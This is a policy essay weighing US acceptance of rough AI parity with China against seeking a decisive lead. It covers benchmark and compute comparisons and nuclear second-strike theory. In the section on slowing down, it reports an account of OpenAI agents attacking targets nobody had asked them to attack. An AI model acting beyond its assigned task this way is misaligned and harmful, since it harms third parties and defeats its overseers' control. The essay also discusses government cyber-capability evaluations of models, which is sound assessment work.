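# Accepting Rough AI Parity with China Instead of Seeking a Decisive Lead

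## The dispute over leading China in AI or settling for parity

The United States and China have rough parity in artificial intelligence (AI) when neither country's AI gives it a large enough advantage to coerce or disarm the other, even if their benchmark scores differ. Some advocates of a more restrained American foreign policy argue that the United States would be safer accepting such a balance than racing for a decisive lead, an advantage that would let it impose its will on every rival. They borrow the idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. Many strategists credit the long peace between Washington and Moscow to mutual vulnerability, in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm no matter what the other does first.

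In this dispute, frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run models, and in practice it comes from specialised chips in data centres. American companies design the best of these chips. The US government uses export controls to restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machinery for making them.

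### The case for a lead

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the top of its 32 recommendations. The commissioners urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the news site MeriTalk reported. They defined AGI as systems that match or surpass people in every cognitive domain. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck" in the broader technology contest, with the leader varying from one technology to another. They apparently saw the close contest as a reason to move faster, an inference that critics soon attacked.

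The fullest case for seeking a lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the maker of the Claude models published in May. *2028* describes two possible futures. In the first, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic presents the second future as the one to avoid, but it looks close to the rough parity that advocates of parity would settle for.

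Anthropic thinks the choice is still open because China is weakest in compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, by using American chips in data centres abroad, and by distillation, which here means collecting an American model's outputs to copy its abilities. In its view, closing these routes would widen the lead, which should then keep growing because more compute allows more experiments and better models help to build their successors. The US government has acted on at least one of the routes. Anthropic complained in May that export law covered chip sales but not remote use. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*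 (2026).

Anthropic's most prominent argument for leading China in AI is that powerful AI could remove a limit on authoritarian governments. These governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that need has restricted their reach. The Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass data collection to control ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and it exports such tools to other autocrats. Anthropic adds that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use everywhere, and that elected governments should have that responsibility.

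*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay directed at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responds that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. This refutes part of the argument, because an American lead would do little for people in China. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, their government gets comparable AI in 2029 or 2030, so the lead delays automated repression by a year or two. But the essay does not address the export of surveillance tools or who writes the norms.

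The military argument for seeking a lead would apply to a strong rival under almost any government. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. The company gave it to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects a lead in AI to produce a lead across military technology, because AI will speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It also expects a lead to provide leverage in negotiations with Beijing and reduce the pressure on American labs to release models before making them safe.

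Still, a lead of 12 to 24 months is not obviously decisive. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and a country 18 months ahead might be unable to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The value of an 18-month lead depends on how fast AI improves in that time.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments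 would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Democracies can slow down, however, only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, as the education writer Stefan Bauschard summarises the essay's passage on China in *The Race to What?* (2026). If they slow more than that, China pulls ahead, which Amodei thinks "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. In the same essay, he therefore asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Amodei predicted that such measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

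The American lead gives the United States time to slow AI development, but that time looks short. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety research an extra year or two. Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were "at least several months" ahead. Unless that lead has since grown a good deal, the United States cannot slow down as he wants and stay ahead without either holding China back or persuading it to slow down too. He proposes to do both. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator interviewed by the Global Times, calls it contradictory to seek cooperation from a country while trying to restrain it, and the two aims are at least awkward to pursue together. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as "further proof" that the United States seeks "technological hegemony".

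Amodei's position on China did not soften in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he again paired talks with Beijing on safety with "holding the line on export controls". He now also outlined federal legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and welcomed a new hotline through which the two governments are to report AI incidents to each other. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely sympathetic commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei's essay also backs three bills on export controls, and endorses its claim that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

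### Restraint as a grand strategy

A grand strategy is a state's theory of how best to make itself secure. Restraint is the American school that favours fewer military commitments and does not treat a rival's growth as a threat in itself. Its adherents argue that the United States is already very safe because of its location and nuclear weapons. They conclude that most foreign military engagements add little to its security, and that some reduce it by drawing the country into other states' wars.

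In 2026 Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to AI in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. China's pursuit of dominance in AI, they write, "is not an existential threat". They argue that a gap in capability between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, which they would judge by whether an AI-powered China would endanger the American homeland. They therefore think Washington should invest at home in data, compute and energy, and rely less on trade restrictions, which invite retaliation in kind. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and it has already imposed export controls on critical minerals once during a trade dispute, though it later walked them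 back.

Lonergan and Jensen argue that the United States "should strive to be the global leader in AI", not settle for parity, but they see no reason to panic if it fails. Their reasoning implies that even parity is unnecessary. If nuclear weapons secure the homeland, they do so whether America is somewhat ahead, level or somewhat behind. The argument is weakest on how far behind America could safely fall. Lonergan and Jensen concede that a big enough gap would matter, but they do not estimate how big, or ask whether AI could one day weaken the nuclear deterrent on which their confidence rests.

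### From a close race to a truce

A more direct argument against racing came in March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser gets a bullet in the head. Running may be reasonable for someone who starts nine and a half miles ahead, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Both sides have a real chance of losing a close race, so two countries that fear permanent domination should want to race less as the gap between them shrinks.

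Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, then consider the objection that an AI race has no fixed end and that its rewards may grow faster than the lead. In their illustrative numbers, AI that is 5 percent better might bring an extra 5 percent of some prize, and AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. They accept this, but argue that it makes the first steps away from a tie the least valuable, and that the rival can cancel those steps by matching the investment. They propose instead a joint American and Chinese laboratory, kept at the frontier, through which both countries would obtain transformative AI at about the same time.

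Goldstein and Salib agree with Anthropic that advantages in AI may compound, but the two sides differ on where the United States stands and how far ahead it could get. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, a country already far ahead has good reason to press on, and Anthropic believes that tighter controls could put America in that position. Much of the dispute is therefore factual. The rest is about whether the race can be called off, since each government would suspect the other of training models in secret. Goldstein and Salib admit this problem and point to the inspections under the New START nuclear treaty as a precedent, though those inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

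### The parity argument in five premises

Put together from its various sources, the argument that the United States should accept rough parity runs as follows.

1. A decisive lead is unlikely, or its holder could not keep it. (See "Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence", "How suddenly one side could pull ahead" and "Whether a first mover could make its lead permanent".)
2. Seeking a decisive lead provokes dangerous reactions from the rival. (See "Why an expected shift in power can lead equals to war".)
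3. Mutual vulnerability deters each side from attacking the other. (See "Mutual vulnerability and parity in nuclear strategy".)
4. Rough parity in AI preserves mutual vulnerability. (See "What rough parity would mean and where the two countries stand" and, again, the section on nuclear deterrence.)
5. Parity can last. (See the sections on sudden jumps and permanent leads, and "Ways of holding a balance: sabotage threats, resilience and verification".)

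The first two premises are reasons not to seek a decisive lead, and the other three are reasons to think parity would be safe. A reader can accept the first two and still doubt the rest. The first two are compatible, because fear of a decisive American lead could drive Beijing to act rashly even if nobody can win one. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

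If one country's AI improved very suddenly and the country then made its advantage permanent, it would have a decisive lead, contrary to premise 1, and parity would end, contrary to premise 5. Because the same event would defeat both premises, the five premises are less independent than they appear. The argument also addresses only war and coercion. Close competition might make AI accidents more likely even while it kept the peace, a risk discussed in "Whether close competition makes AI development less safe".

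Few authors defend all five premises. Lonergan and Jensen rely on the nuclear form of the third and hold a weaker version of the first, that a Chinese lead short of some unstated size would not endanger America. Goldstein and Salib argue mainly for the second. They warn that just expecting a rival to leap ahead could lead either country to start a war while it still had a chance, and they think a balance would last only with joint development and inspection. Bauschard shares their fear of provoking China and doubts that "leading in AI" means anything until someone specifies which capability and by how much. But he wants the United States to keep pace, with enough economic and military strength to deter attack. The strategist Michael Mazarr comes closer to recommending parity outright. His proposal combines staying even in AI with restraint and strong defences.

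Others reject an all-out race but still want the United States to finish first. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, takes this position and insists on reciprocal restraint from China. By definition, rough parity allows a modest American lead, as long as it is too small to coerce or disarm China. But Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual one.

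## What rough parity would mean and where the two countries stand

Two countries can be equal in AI in at least four ways. Their best models can be equally capable, they can have equal compute, their economies and armed forces can make equal use of AI, or they can be equally able to hurt each other. The argument for accepting parity depends on the last of these, because a government deciding whether to attack or give in to a threat considers what its rival could do to it. The other three matter to the argument only to the extent that they affect that ability. More compute helps a country build better models, and better models may lead to better weapons, but each step takes time and can fail.

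A country with better AI models can still have less advanced AI in its military than its rival does. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, cites reports that the American military planned its recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was 20 months old. He blames a certification process that can take more than a year, and thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If China's best model were eight months behind America's and Chinese forces adopted it two months after its release, they would have AI about ten months more advanced than American forces still using a 20-month-old model.

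A country can also be far behind in compute but close in models. China has a fraction of America's compute, yet its models are only months behind. A country that trailed in models, compute and use of AI could still do its rival unacceptable harm with nuclear weapons, which don't need AI.

### What accepting parity would require of Washington

"Accepting parity" can describe different policies. The United States could compete as hard as it likes but not resort to war or sabotage if China catches up. It could decline to widen its lead, for instance by not adding to its export controls, while American companies continue improving their models. Or it could help China catch up by providing chips, model weights or know-how. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would help China in this way by giving both countries frontier models.

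The argument from restraint requires Washington, at most, not to widen its lead. If a Chinese gain is not a threat in itself, the United States does not need to prevent it, but has no duty to bring it about either. A good argument against selling China the best chips is therefore not, by itself, an argument against restraint.

Existing export controls are harder to classify. Repealing them would help China compared with today, but a defender of repeal could call it only an end to American interference. Graylin wants to narrow the controls to military threats and weapons of mass destruction, though he grants that some controls might gain time if the two countries went to war. Looser rules might also change less than either side expects. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying it. Graylin, citing remarks by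 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reports that Nvidia had sold none to China.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts describe China's distance from the frontier either as a lag, meaning how many months behind it is, or as a gap, meaning how much less capable its AI is at a given moment.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. In late 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months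 and eight points behind the best closed ones.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026 and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. American models had gained at least 12 points in less than a year, more than the gap between the two countries at the end of 2025. China had to improve by the same amount to keep the gap from growing.

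The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the test results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fits one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese models, and compares the two lines.

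In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model.

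In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios covered under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models, and it cost 40 percent less. The Decoder reported that Kimi also came first in a front-end coding ranking based on human preferences. But Kimi solved about 39 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

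Kimi K3's hacking results were also well below the frontier. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, a model must attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing, the most severe outcome, in about 20 cases, while Kimi did so in none. Such tests come closer than general benchmarks to measuring the ability to do harm, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

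The latest estimates are also about hacking. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models for Epoch AI and found a lag of six to seven months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI counts back from the open model's release, while Epoch apparently counts back from October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so its lag at release was probably four or five months, which roughly agrees with UK AISI's estimate. Labs release models only every few weeks or months, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. This makes any estimate sensitive to the method,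 because the lag grows every day until the follower's next release and then suddenly drops.

The contest looks much closer when the gap is measured in percent. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. Small percentage gaps can hide large differences when models score close to 100 percent on a test. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 percent, so DeepSeek's model made about four times as many mistakes.

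### Why the measurements mislead

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. V4 Pro was as good as American models about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI found it eight months behind on a broader set of tests. The table gives some of CAISI's results. CAISI describes the last two benchmarks as held out, meaning that developers could not easily have trained on them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
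|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |

Labs outside China also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls mild forms of this standard at many labs, which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. Z.ai has an extra motive because its scores affect its share price. Even without tuning, benchmarks become less informative over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one set of tests, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leader nears the maximum score, the follower appears to catch up even if the leader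 has moved on to harder problems.

Public comparisons such as CAISI's trend lines also leave out models that companies have not publicly released. In the month that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, its powerful hacking model, only to selected partners. The American lead across all models was therefore probably larger than its lead in publicly available ones. Chinese labs may have unreleased models as well, and each government would need some way to verify the balance before trusting it (see "Ways of holding a balance: sabotage threats, resilience and verification").

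Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is an even rougher guide to where the two countries stand, because it leaves out China's closed models. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao is closed, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be shifting from open releases to keeping their best models proprietary. If so, the best open-weight model will increasingly understate what China can do.

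Distillation means that a short lag may partly reflect American work. A lab that relies on it can follow closely but would find it hard to overtake the model it copies, and would fall back if it lost access to that model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weak hacking results. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, so their outputs would offer little to copy. Graylin doubts that most Chinese progress comes from copying. He notes that labs everywhere distil from one another, that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that the American company Cursor built one of its coding models on a Chinese one. This evidence doesn't establish how far behind Chinese labs would be without American outputs.

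Apart from hidden or closed Chinese models, these errors mostly make the American lead look smaller than it is. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is probably too low. It is close to DeepSeek's figures for its own model but shorter than any lag independent testers found.

### The larger difference in compute

China is much further behind in compute. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers mostly use for AI, and China had 15 percent. An estimate that Anthropic cites puts Nvidia's output at 25 times Huawei's in 2026 and 50 times in 2027.

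Segal's figures cover installed machines, while Anthropic's compare a year's production at two companies. If production stays this unequal, the installed ratio should grow, but it need not approach 50 to one, because Nvidia sells to many countries, Huawei is not China's only supplier, and Chinese companies rent American chips abroad or smuggle them in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. On the other hand, the comparison with Nvidia omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Another estimate in Anthropic's paper is a better guide to the national balance. It puts American compute at roughly 11 times that of China's AI sector if America tightened its controls. Anthropic wants those controls and competes with the companies they would restrict, so its choice of figures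 deserves some caution. But it also cites executives at top Chinese labs who name scarce compute as a main constraint.

This difference would matter even if the two countries had equally capable models, because compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how long each can work on a problem. If both had the same model but one had ten times the compute, that country could put about ten times as many AI agents to work on weapons research, hacking or developing the next model.

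### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Some analysts think that comparing models misses the point because the two countries want different things. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American approach to a series of sprints and the Chinese approach to a marathon. Graylin writes that the American government and industry are pursuing superintelligence while Chinese companies spread "good enough" AI through the economy. He reports that more than 100 million people use Doubao each day, that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that briefly has the top-ranked model.

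The writer Dan Wang reaches a similar conclusion from China's record in technology. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says China is "behind the US, but not by years". He expects that if an American lab builds superintelligence, Chinese labs will follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him, adds that getting the bomb first mattered far more in the Second World War than in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on whether the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

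Graylin also compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In his analogy, America is hunting the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares, so America risks ending up with nothing. Graylin assumes that superintelligence requires cooperation, but an American company might well build it without Chinese help. For the analogy to hold, he would have to show that the company could not do so safely, or that the result would be worth little without cooperation.

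Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line. It divides the competition into intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience (staying politically stable through the economic upheaval). It ranks intelligence, or frontier capability, highest because it drives most of the rest. Better models attract customers at home and abroad and speed up research in other fields. Anthropic also expects that if a model has a new military ability, the government that controls the model will field that ability within weeks. Yet it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

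Each side is right about some uses of AI. A better model brings immediate gains where software can do the whole job. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A weaker model would have found fewer of those bugs, however widely a country had deployed it in factories. AI research is probably similar, since researchers can immediately use a better model to develop its successor. Industry and conventional armed forces benefit more slowly because they also need machines, training and new procedures. The use of a 20-month-old model in American war planning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast of weeks. China could therefore gain on the United States in production and conventional military power without having the best model, while an American lead would matter most in hacking and AI research.

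### A modest American lead

The United States has a modest lead. Its released models are roughly four to eight months ahead on most broad measures, its unreleased ones may be further ahead, and it has several times China's compute. China leads in industrial robots and may be quicker to put AI into government service. No published test suggests that the American advantage is large enough to coerce or disarm China, so the present balance still counts as rough parity. Washington can either leave the lead about where it is, at the risk that it shrinks, or try to extend it to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

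## Mutual vulnerability and parity in nuclear strategy

The third premise of the parity argument, that mutual vulnerability deters each side from attacking the other, comes mainly from American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s. Bernard Brodie had set their task in 1946, when he wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. His successors tried to work out which weapons, and how many, would do that. They gave less weight to equal strength than the word "parity" suggests.

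### Why a secure second strike removes the reward for attacking first

A country that launches a surprise nuclear attack hopes to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival can use them. If enough of those weapons would survive to devastate the attacker's own cities, the rival has a secure second strike, and the attacker gains nothing by striking first. A secure second strike also makes the rival less likely to fire its missiles on a false warning, because it doesn't fear losing them in a surprise attack and can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

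Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, complained in the late 1950s that Washington was responding to Soviet rockets by demanding more and better rockets. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that this confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. Even a large force could fail to deter, because a single old bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, a country must be able "to strike back in spite of it".

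The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, compared two opposing retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Each side leaves its people exposed to the other's weapons, which gives both a reason not to attack. Schelling concluded that weapons able to hit cities but not missiles are more stabilising, because they are useless for a disarming attack. Missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles tempt their owner to strike first and give the other side a reason to fire before it loses its weapons, even though targeting missiles may seem more humane than targeting cities.

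The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further. He thought that once neither side can confidently disarm the other, "force comparisons are irrelevant", as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*. In his view a small arsenal deters as well as a large one, and even poor states can easily build one that would survive an attack. He reasoned that nuclear weapons leave less room for wishful thinking. Germany and France went to war in 1914 each hoping to win, although both believed their forces were quite evenly matched. A government that misjudges a conventional war risks defeat, but one that misjudges a nuclear war risks annihilation, and it can see that danger without a close count of warheads. If Waltz is right, equality was not what prevented a third world war.

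Robert Jervis, another political scientist, called this change the nuclear revolution. He argued in his 1979 essay *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* that a larger arsenal does little for a country that still cannot protect its own people.

### How many weapons would survive

Disarming a rival is hard because some warheads are likely to survive even a very effective attack. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack. On average, 10 survive. If each warhead's fate is independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500, and the chance that fewer than five survive is below 3 percent. An attacker that expects to destroy 95 percent of its rival's arsenal should still expect to lose several cities.

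The table compares this force with a larger one that is easier to destroy and a smaller one that is harder to destroy.

| Warheads | Chance that each survives | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 0.0035% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |

Twenty well-hidden warheads are a far more reliable deterrent than 1,000 exposed ones. A country that wants to deter an attack should therefore put survivability ahead of equal numbers.

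These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. In reality, one failure could disable many weapons at once. The attacker might destroy the command system that transmits the order to fire, or discover how to track every submarine of one type. In the extreme case, all 200 warheads either survive or are lost together. The average number of survivors is still ten, but there is a 95 percent chance that none survives. Even a 1 percent chance of a single failure disabling every warhead would make complete disarmament nearly 300 times as likely as in the original calculation. This is why countries spread their weapons among submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles. Very advanced AI might create a common weakness by revealing hidden submarines and mobile missiles, though the Modern War Institute notes that it could also improve concealment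 (see "Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence").

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used a related calculation to test whether a treaty should limit missiles to a low number. He assumed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three quarters of them, which takes two shots at each and more than 800 missiles. If the defender has 800, the attacker must destroy seven eighths, which takes three shots at each and more than 2,400 missiles.

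If two countries had 200 missiles each, whichever struck first could come close to disarming the other. With 800 each, they would still have parity, but neither could do this. Deep cuts to equal numbers might therefore make a surprise attack more tempting, contrary to what supporters of disarmament would expect.

In Schelling's example, each missile carries one warhead. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried three, each aimed at a different target. 800 such missiles carry 2,400 warheads, which under Schelling's assumptions is about enough to reduce an opposing force of 800 missiles to 100. A technical change can undermine a stable balance even if both sides still have the same number of missiles.

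### Why protecting cities can alarm the other side

Defending one's own people against missiles can weaken the other side's second strike. Suppose the attacker in the first calculation also has a shield that can shoot down 20 warheads. The shield would make little difference against an attack by all 200, but it might stop all of the ten or so that survive a surprise attack. A modest defence is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first. Even if the country building it wants only to save lives, its rival cannot rely on that, and will probably build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner.

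This reasoning led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended. The treaty allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A companion agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited offensive missiles. Supporters hoped that if neither side could block retaliation, neither would need to keep enlarging its arsenal to be sure it could retaliate.

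*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's influence, doubts that the treaty achieved much. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on a defensive system called Galosh. Few American experts thought it would work, and the United States had cheap ways to overcome it, so it might have done better to let the Soviets waste the money. The Soviets found it bizarre to call defences destabilising. President Nixon had not accepted the theory behind his own treaty either. Declassified records show that he wanted nuclear superiority and saw political advantages in acting "recklessly" with it in a crisis.

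The United States and the Soviet Union respected the treaties' limits on numbers but continued to compete in areas the treaties did not limit, and spent far more on the quality of their weapons. The United States developed the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, which were accurate enough to threaten Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union aimed new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, at least when missile defense is expensive and unlikely to work, but not that they will then stop looking for an advantage. An agreement that capped one measurable part of AI, such as compute, could similarly shift competition to the parts it did not cap.

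### Whether parity or the fear of retaliation kept the peace

The Soviet Union did not match the United States in numbers of long-range missiles until about 1970. By then the two countries had come through their most dangerous crises, over Berlin and Cuba, without a nuclear war. If parity had been necessary for deterrence, Washington should have felt free to attack before 1970.

The record of the Berlin crisis suggests that the American nuclear advantage did not make a threat of all-out attack credible. In July 1961 Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on defending West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany and which NATO could not hold with conventional forces. He assumed that an early threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible. Yet *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes the American advantage as still overwhelming, and perhaps militarily meaningful, in 1963.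 American leaders could not be confident of destroying every Soviet weapon, and a few surviving weapons would have been enough to destroy American cities.

China faced two far stronger nuclear powers for decades and, until recently, appeared fairly relaxed about it. Its leaders seem to have shared Waltz's view that a small force is enough to deter an attack.

Parity did not bring better political relations either. The superpowers reached an implicit settlement in Europe in 1963, when America was well ahead. Moscow stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin, and Washington committed to keeping West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons. Détente collapsed in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* concludes that political interests shaped the relationship far more than the balance of weapons did. This explanation also weakens the case for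 assured retaliation, because perhaps neither side ever wanted a war badly enough for deterrence to matter. A single rivalry cannot settle that question, but it does show that numerical parity was unnecessary.

Second-strike theory implies that a large gap in AI capability could be stable as long as neither country's AI could prevent the other from retaliating. It also implies that parity would be dangerous if both countries had AI that could find and disable the other's nuclear forces, because each would then have a reason to attack first.

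### The case for superiority

Other strategists believe that nuclear superiority remains valuable even when both sides can retaliate. Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other gives in. Kroenig argues that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that a country that would suffer less can tolerate more danger, so it should win more crises.

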